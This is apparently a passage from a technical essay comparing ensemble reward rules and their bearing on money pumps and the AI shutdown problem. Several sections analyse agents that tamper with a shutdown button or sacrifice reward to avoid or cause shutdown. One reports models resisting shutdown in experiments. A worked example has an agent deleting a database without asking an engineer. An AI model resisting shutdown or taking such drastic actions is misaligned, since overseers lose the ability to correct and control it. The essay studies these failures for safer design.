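This second pump follows a general design from Elga and Gustafsson (2026), *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*. They consider agents with complete and transitive preferences who, like the people in Ellsberg's experiment, prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. The policy-level minimum fits this pattern because it assigns a value of 1 to a bet that pays 2 on heads, but 0 to X, which pays 2 only if the second member is right, and 0 to Y.

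Elga and Gustafsson prove that any such agent has a pair of options whose ranking reverses when the agent learns about some further fact, whatever it learns. A trader can use this reversal to exploit the agent. The proof assumes that the agent ignores possibilities ruled out by what it has learned, and that any strict preference survives a small enough penalty. According to Elga and Gustafsson, an earlier paper by Al-Najjar and Weinstein claimed that agents escape the problem if they take their future choices into account. Elga and Gustafsson show that a trader can still exploit these agents.

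### Remedies and their costs

The agent could secure (1, 1) by committing to the coin-flip plan, an approach philosophers call resolute choice. But after heads it must then take X, even though its own rule ranks Z higher. Petersen's rule is less demanding for an agent with incomplete preferences, because that agent does not prefer Z to X after heads and so never acts against a preference by keeping to the plan. *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (Rabinowicz 1995) proposes "wise choice", in which an agent uses foresight and may also adjust its preferences to fit the plan it has chosen.

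Ordinary training already provides a commitment, because a policy optimised for the policy-level minimum and then frozen gives X half the time and Y half the time without applying the rule again. The problem arises in systems that use the rule while they run, such as a planner that recalculates its best policy after each event. A developer with a policy-level objective should therefore check whether any part of the system applies that objective again after deployment.

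The agent could instead plan around its own later choices, which is known as sophisticated choice. It then makes no plans that it will abandon, but it misses the (1, 1) that a commitment would have secured. It will also give up as much as half a point per member to stop Z from becoming available. A developer may not want an agent to give up reward to remove its own future options.

A third remedy changes the set of reward functions over which the agent takes its worst case. The developer adds every function that matches one member of the set after heads and the same or another member after tails. One of these functions scores X at 0 after heads and Y at 0 after tails, so the coin-flip plan is now worth 0. The agent prefers Z both before and after the coin lands, so it has no reason to change its plan. Economists call a set that contains all such combinations rectangular. The set has to match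 the order in which the agent learns things, so the developer must know that order in advance. The larger set also removes the hedging that distinguished the policy-level rule.

In this example, the enlarged set gives the same values as the response-level minimum. The response-level minimum rule is ordinary expected utility with one reward function, so an agent that follows it keeps to its plans. The agent prefers Z to the coin flip from the start, even though every ensemble member scores the coin flip higher on average.

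### Giving up independence or giving up completeness

An agent using the policy-level minimum abandons its plan because the rule violates independence. The unanimity rule satisfies independence, so it can't force this kind of reversal. If every member preferred the new option after heads and the new option after tails, then before the coin landed every member would also have preferred the plan that takes the new option in each case.

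Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, argued that there is a general difference between giving up independence and giving up ordering, the axiom that requires preferences to be complete and transitive. According to the journal's *Editors' Note*, he claims that giving up independence leads to a kind of incoherence over a sequence of choices that doesn't arise under Isaac Levi's theory, which gives up ordering. Elga and Gustafsson describe the incoherence as ending up with a lottery that the agent initially ranked below something it could have guaranteed by choosing differently.

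Seidenfeld's argument relies on the principle that if an agent will be indifferent between two options at a later choice, replacing one with the other shouldn't affect whether an earlier choice is acceptable. The policy-level minimum doesn't fit this principle well. It ranks X and Y each equal to an option scored (0, 0), so replacing X after heads and Y after tails with that option makes no difference to the agent once the coin has landed. Before the toss, however, the same replacement cuts the plan's value from 1 to 0. Under the unanimity rule, two options tie only if every member gives them equal scores, so replacing one with the other leaves every plan's average scores unchanged.

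In reply, Edward McClennen preferred to give up independence and keep ordering, and he defended resolute choice. Peter Hammond opposed weakening expected utility theory at all. Others questioned the principle about ties, because someone who rejects independence has little reason to accept it. Seidenfeld offered a separate proof of the principle, which Rabinowicz judged invalid. Seidenfeld answered that the proof applies only when the agent's preferences are stable throughout, and Rabinowicz responded in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* (2000) by clarifying what stability means. Steele argues from sure losses in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), and uses Seidenfeld's contrast for readers who don't think sure losses matter.

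For ensembles, the contrast holds even if the dispute about ties remains unsettled. A unanimity agent can always carry out an undominated plan without choosing anything it ranks lower at the time, but it may end up with a loss if it treats each choice separately. For example, it may take Z after heads when it would also have taken Z after tails, and every member scores that plan below the coin flip. A policy-level agent that reapplies its rule will make that mistake unless something stops it.

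The table shows which arguments apply to each rule, assuming that agents with complete preferences look ahead and that an agent using Petersen's rule follows one plan throughout.

| Rule | Pays to go from A to A⁻ | Keeps A and misses A⁺ | Abandons the coin-flip plan for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, random choice between unranked options | Possible, never forced | Possible, never forced | Possible, never forced |
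| Unanimity, no swap unless every member agrees | No | Yes | No |
| Unanimity with Petersen's rule | No | No | No |
| Policy-level minimum | No | No | Yes, unless it is committed |
| Response-level minimum | No | No | No, it prefers Z from the start |
| Fixed weighted average | No | No | No |

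## Arguments about vetoes, caution and shutdown

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which each member can block any change. An ensemble that ranks options by their lowest score follows a different rule, though it can look similar because one member's low score is enough to pull an option down. A commenter on the post likened the two in roughly this way, then corrected the comparison with an example that uses the same scores as A and B, (1, 3) and (3, 2). The worst-case rule picks B, although the second member scores B lower than A and would have blocked a change from A to B.

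The worst-case rule does give each member some power to block. It ranks f above g exactly when

R_i(f) > min_j R_j(g) for every member i.

Under the worst-case rule, any member can therefore keep f from replacing g by scoring f no higher than g's lowest score. Under the unanimity rule, the member's own score for g matters instead. Suppose the agent holds A, whose lowest score is 1. Under the worst-case rule, the second member could block B only by scoring it at 1 or lower, even though it scores A at 3. The rule places no limit on how far a member's score can fall in a replacement. For example, it ranks (1.1, 1.1) above (1, 1000).

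Comparing the worst-case rule to a committee whose members each have a veto is accurate when every member gives the current option the same score. If that option scores (2, 2), its lowest score is also each member's score, so the agent switches only to an option that every member scores above 2.

In a policy trained with a KL penalty, even a very low score from one reward model only makes a response rarer. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, a response whose lowest score is 5 points below another's still appears about 0.7% as often as the other.

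### When one member doesn't overestimate

Coste and colleagues give a narrower reason for using the minimum. They expect the policy to avoid overoptimisation as long as at least one ensemble member doesn't overestimate the true reward.

Suppose the second member is exactly right, so A is truly worth 3 and B is worth 2. The assumption holds for both options. But moving from A to B raises the lowest score from 1 to 2 while the true reward falls from 3 to 2, the pattern that Coste and colleagues call overoptimisation.

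The assumption does guarantee a minimum value if the zero points are fixed. An agent that picks B gets an option truly worth at least 2, which is B's lowest score.

The unanimity rule doesn't recommend the losing switch from A to B, but it also wouldn't recommend that switch if the first member were right.

### Worst case over beliefs

The commenter was thinking of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed for agents that can't model their environment exactly. A standard Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that could happen, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some of it open. For example, it might state that the even-numbered bits of a sequence come from a fair coin and leave the odd-numbered bits unspecified. This amounts to a set of probability distributions, and the agent scores a policy by its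 lowest expected utility across the set. If the agent gives hypothesis H_k a probability p_k, a policy π scores

Σ_k p_k · min_{P ∈ H_k} E_P[ U(π) ].

Each policy gets one number, so the agent ranks every pair of policies, even though it has no single probability for the odd-numbered bits. An agent that applied Bewley's unanimity rule to the same distributions would leave some pairs unranked.

Infra-Bayesian agents also avoid the change of plan that occurs when an agent keeps reapplying the policy-level minimum. After each observation, they keep track of the value their plan would have had if they had observed something else. Suppose the plan is X on heads and Y on tails, and the coin lands heads. The agent can keep X, at (0, 2), or switch to Z, at (0.5, 0.5). Averaging each option with Y, at (2, 0), gives (1, 1) for keeping X and (1.25, 0.25) for switching. The agent keeps X because the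 minimum is then 1 rather than 0.25.

### Disagreement and drastic action

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) lists doing nothing among the ways an agent might respond when its objective leaves two outcomes unranked. A worst-case ensemble whose members disagree may not be similarly cautious.

Suppose an agent maintains a company's database. It can leave the database alone, ask an engineer what to do, or delete and rebuild it. In the last two columns, each option's score is its lowest improvement over a fixed baseline.

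| Option | R_1 | R_2 | Lowest score | Baseline: leave it alone | Baseline: rebuild it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Ask an engineer | 1.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Delete and rebuild | 5 | 2 | 2 | −7 | 0 |

The worst-case agent deletes the database, even though the second member scores deletion 7 points below leaving it alone and the average also favours leaving it alone, by 5 to 3.5. Asking an engineer is just another option here, and it loses because its lowest score, 1.5, is below deletion's lowest score.

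A baseline makes an agent cautious only if the baseline is itself cautious. The agent does nothing when the baseline is to leave the database alone. But if a rebuild is already scheduled and the developer uses that as the baseline, the agent deletes the database.

The worst-case rule can produce caution without a baseline if every member gives doing nothing a fairly high score. If both members gave leaving the database alone a 3, that option's lowest score would be higher than the rebuild's, and the agent would choose it.

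Incomplete preferences do not guarantee caution either. The unanimity rule ranks none of the three options above another, so an agent that chooses among them at random deletes the database a third of the time.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard. The theorems concern an agent's preferences over lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories according to the agent's beliefs.

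In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its action changes only the probability of a press. The theorem has six conditions.

- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's ranking of two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- **Transitivity:** the agent's preferences over lotteries are transitive.
- **Backward Induction:** the agent predicts what it will choose at the next step and uses the prediction to evaluate its current actions.
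- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** moving probability between two tied parts of a lottery produces another lottery that ties with the first.
- **Better Chances:** the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance.

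Under these conditions, an agent will try to prevent a button press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press. The conditions don't include completeness, but the theorem predicts tampering only when the agent prefers one of these outcomes to the other.

The Second Theorem shows that such preferences will be common, given Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. If an agent with complete preferences has no preference between two options, it is indifferent between them, so any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley's example is an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in a short trajectory or a long one, and that always prefers more facts when the trajectories are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. The agent can lack a preference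 in at most 6 of these pairs, so it prefers one trajectory to the other in at least 30.

The Third Theorem shows that agents will make sacrifices to influence the button. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. A number represents the agent's success at each time step, and two trajectories tie if they have the same numbers and the same shutdown time. The agent must also be minimally patient, meaning that in at least one case it gives up some success now for enough success later, and in the same case refuses a bad enough trade in the other direction.

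For example, suppose an agent prefers scoring 3 and then 4 to scoring 3 and then shutting down. If it is patient enough to prefer 2 and then 6 to 3 and then 4, transitivity implies that it prefers 2 and then 6 to 3 followed by shutdown. It will give up a point at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second. An agent that prefers early shutdown will similarly give up points to cause it. More patient agents will give up more points.

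Thornley looks for a condition that developers could make a useful agent violate. An earlier proposal by Stuart Armstrong adjusts the agent's utility so that it is always indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed. Such an agent violates Option Set Independence, but Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents fail to be shutdownable. Thornley instead proposes training agents that violate Completeness.

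### Which conditions a minimum satisfies

We can check the conditions on preferences for each kind of minimum, leaving out any KL penalty.

| Condition | Theorems | Response-level minimum | Policy-level minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | All three | Holds | Holds |
| Transitivity | All three | Holds | Holds |
| Completeness | Second and Third | Holds | Holds |
| Better Chances | First | Holds | Can fail |
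| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | First | Holds | Can fail |

The response-level minimum gives each trajectory one number and then averages. If V is this average, raising the chance of X from q to p, with Y otherwise, changes the value by

(p − q) · [ V(X) − V(Y) ].

This is positive exactly when X is better than Y and zero when they tie, so the last two conditions hold. The other conditions depend on how the agent plans and what the ensemble's members reward. An ensemble scored this way therefore gives no more protection against the theorems than a single reward model does.

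The policy-level minimum can violate the last two conditions, which might seem like a way out. Thornley doesn't discuss ensembles, but we can derive what happens in a small case. Suppose the members score what follows a press at (0, 2) and what happens without one at (2, 0). If the probability of a press is p, the average scores are (2 − 2p, 2p), so the value is

2 · min(p, 1 − p).

The agent is indifferent between the button being certain to be pressed and certain not to be pressed, because both have a value of 0. Better Chances and Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries each then require it to be indifferent to the probability of a press. But the agent prefers a probability of 50%, which has a value of 1.

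If there is a 20% chance that people will press the button, leaving the button alone is worth 0.4 to the agent, and it would give up almost 0.6 points under each member to raise the chance to 50%. If there is a 90% chance, leaving the button alone is worth 0.2, and the agent would give up to 0.8 points to lower the chance to 50%. The agent therefore has a reason to tamper with the button even though it doesn't prefer either outcome.

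This fits Thornley's doubts about violating these conditions. He says Better Chances seems necessary for minimally sensible action under uncertainty, and he finds it hard to see how violating the other condition could keep an agent shutdownable. An agent that is sure not to tamper must violate at least one condition of the theorems, but violating one isn't enough to prevent tampering.

In this example, all the probabilities of a press are incomparable under the unanimity rule. An agent that changes nothing unless its members agree will leave the button alone. An agent that chooses at random among unranked options may tamper with it, even if tampering itself reduces both members' scores. For example, if 0.5 is deducted from each score for raising the probability from 20% to 50%, the scores change from (1.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5). The second member still scores this higher, so the rule doesn't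 exclude it.

### Where the gaps have to be

Thornley's proposal requires preference gaps only between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley has also proposed a principle for uncertain outcomes, called Timestep Dominance. Under this principle, the agent prefers one lottery to another if the first has at least as high an expected utility given shutdown at each possible time, and a higher one for at least one time.

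Suppose leaving the button alone gives a total of 1 if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late, and early shutdown is 90% likely. Blocking the button lowers each total by 1, to 0 and 2, but makes late shutdown 90% likely. Blocking therefore has the higher expected total, 1.8 against 1.2. But leaving the button alone is better by a point whether shutdown comes early or late, so an agent that follows Timestep Dominance prefers to leave it alone.

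An ordinary ensemble has preference gaps only where its members disagree. If every member scores trajectories by these totals, every member scores blocking the button higher, so the unanimity rule and the worst-case rule both rank it higher too. Disagreements about other matters, such as writing style, don't change this.

A developer could create the right gaps by giving one ensemble member a bonus for length and the other an equal penalty. Let u be a trajectory's ordinary reward, between 0 and 10, and L its length. One member's reward would then be u + 100L and the other's u − 100L.

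| Trajectory | R_1 | R_2 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1, u = 3 | 103 | −97 | −97 |
| Length 1, u = 5 | 105 | −95 | −95 |
| Length 2, u = 9 | 209 | −191 | −191 |

The unanimity rule ranks the second trajectory above the first and does not rank either against the third, as Thornley's proposal requires. The worst-case rule ranks every shorter trajectory above every longer one, so the same two members produce an agent that tries to cause its own shutdown.

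Even under the unanimity rule, leaving the shutdown button alone and blocking it would be incomparable. So the agent would still need Timestep Dominance, or a rule against changing anything unless the reward models agree, to leave the button alone reliably.

### Thorstad's criticisms

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that results like Thornley's don't show that people would struggle to shut down an agent about to cause an existential catastrophe. One objection is that Thornley's First Theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. Thorstad gives the example of a pet dog that would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to.

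A shutdown request can change an agent's choice in two ways. First, it is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about the outcome may prefer to shut down. Second, an agent may care about respecting requests. Such an agent would not be indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tampered with the button after being asked to shut down, which violates one of the theorem's conditions.

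This reply relies on assumptions about the agent's beliefs and goals. Thorstad accepts that someone could defend the opposite assumption, that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or care little about them, but notes that Thornley's argument doesn't establish it. Thornley's problem is also broader, because it requires agents to leave the button alone in general, not only when a catastrophe is near.

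An agent with complete preferences can still respond to a shutdown request. Suppose one ensemble member scores progress on the task and the other scores respect for requests. After a request, they score shutting down at (0, 5) and continuing at (8, −4). The worst-case agent shuts down, because 0 is higher than −4. But if stopping halfway would ruin the task, so that shutting down scores (−6, 5), the agent continues. Whether it obeys depends on how low the worst score for each option is.

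Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence for shutdown resistance limited. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, resistance disappeared when researchers told three leading models how to shut themselves down. Thorstad adds that none of the tasks in the original study involved serious harm.

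Another criticism of Thornley's proposal is that an agent with no preference about the length of its run gives up benefits that it could get only by running longer. Suppose it can collect 1 coin in a short run or c coins in a long one. An agent that picks each length half the time collects (1 + c)/2 on average, while an ordinary agent collects c. With c = 100, the loss is 49.5 coins. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, although with two lengths it is always less than half of c. Whether the loss is acceptable depends partly on how likely the ordinary agent is to resist shutdown.

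### Partially ordered objectives

Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't use objectives that rank every pair of outcomes. He starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. In these theorems, several plausible principles together imply a cycle of outcomes, with each better than the next and the last better than the first.

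A partial order can avoid the cycle by leaving some of these pairs unranked. Eckersley proves that it must leave at least two unranked. If it left only one, transitivity along the rest of the cycle would rank that pair.

He considers combining competing objectives with softmin, a smooth version of the minimum that gives most weight to the lowest score. He rejects softmin, weighted sums and voting because the impossibility results apply to all three. They also apply to the ordinary minimum, because it too ranks every pair of options.

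Under Eckersley's proposal, a system needs a way to act when its objective leaves options unranked. As alternatives to doing nothing, he suggests asking a person, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option, treating the options as equally good, or doing research to decide between them. He considers none of these ideal.

He also describes an alternative that assigns each option a probability of being better. The agent takes the option most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. If we treat two ensemble members as equally likely to be right, A has a 50% chance of being better than B, so this agent asks for supervision, while the worst-case rule takes B. Probabilities still don't remove the ethical conflict, because when n principles form a cycle, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated.

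Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He conjectures the opposite for agents with certain, open-ended objectives that always favour more of something, but proves neither claim. By his definitions, a minimum over an ensemble is a certain objective, even if its developers chose it because they were uncertain about the true reward.

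### Vector-valued payoffs

Benavoli and colleagues analyse a game in which a robot can carry out its own proposal, do nothing, or defer to a person, who then accepts the proposal or keeps the status quo. The person has several utility functions, so each payoff is a list of numbers. The robot compares payoffs by dominance and, if it can't rank them, does nothing.

For a robot, deferring to a person is provably never dominated if the person is rational. If the person makes random errors and the robot has no uncertainty about the person's utilities, deferring is always dominated. A robot that learns from fallible people must therefore represent its own uncertainty as well as gaps in their preferences.

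Suppose that in this game A is the status quo, B is the robot's proposal, and the person's two utilities match the two members' scores. The person accepts only proposals that dominate the status quo, so she would keep A. Deferring therefore gives (1, 3), the same as doing nothing, while carrying out the proposal gives (3, 2). These payoffs are incomparable, so the robot takes no action and A remains. A robot that used the lowest score would value its proposal at 2 and deferring at 1, so it would carry out B without asking the person, who would have refused.

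To build such a robot, a developer needs to keep the utilities separate and define a safe status quo. The developer also needs data from people who were allowed to decline to choose, because forced choices hide gaps in their preferences. Benavoli and colleagues expect the robot to defer more often than one with a single utility function, since several utilities are harder to estimate.

Their solution to the shutdown problem compares options first by whether they comply with the person's current instruction about shutdown, and then by how well they accomplish the task. This lexicographic order ranks every pair of options, so the preferences are complete. In the example where stopping would ruin the task, an agent using this order shuts down, while one using the worst-case rule doesn't.

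A fixed bonus for complying with shutdown wouldn't be enough. If the bonus is 10 points and evading shutdown gains 3 points on each remaining task, the agent complies when three tasks are left but evades shutdown when four are left. A lexicographic order avoids this because no amount of task reward can outweigh compliance. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to implement such an order. They also warn that strict priorities can paralyse an agent when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a literal rule against killing might forbid driving. They consider shutdown more manageable because the instruction is clear and developers can prepare a safe way to stop.

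### The case for a decisive rule

Doing nothing can be dangerous too. Suppose a system controls a dam during heavy rain. One member of the ensemble predicts that the dam will fail if the gates stay shut, and the other predicts that it will hold. The first scores keeping the gates shut at −100, and the second scores it at 0. Both score opening the gates, which floods some fields, at −5. Under the worst-case rule, the system opens the gates. The unanimity rule can't rank the two options, so a system that changes nothing without agreement keeps the gates shut. It could ask a person to decide, but that helps only if someone answers in time.

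A worst-case rule also lets a developer add one specialised member as a safeguard. Suppose this member scores any trajectory with tampering with the shutdown button at −1,000, and no member scores any other trajectory that low. The worst-case rule then ranks every trajectory with tampering below every trajectory without it. Under the unanimity rule, tampering is unranked against an alternative whenever another member scores tampering higher, so an agent that chooses at random between unranked options might still tamper.

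The safeguard works only if the member detects every form of tampering. Thornley doubts that developers could currently be confident of training an aversion to manipulation that is both general and strong enough. Taking the minimum makes the aversion strong, but it doesn't help the member detect forms of tampering it hasn't learned to detect.
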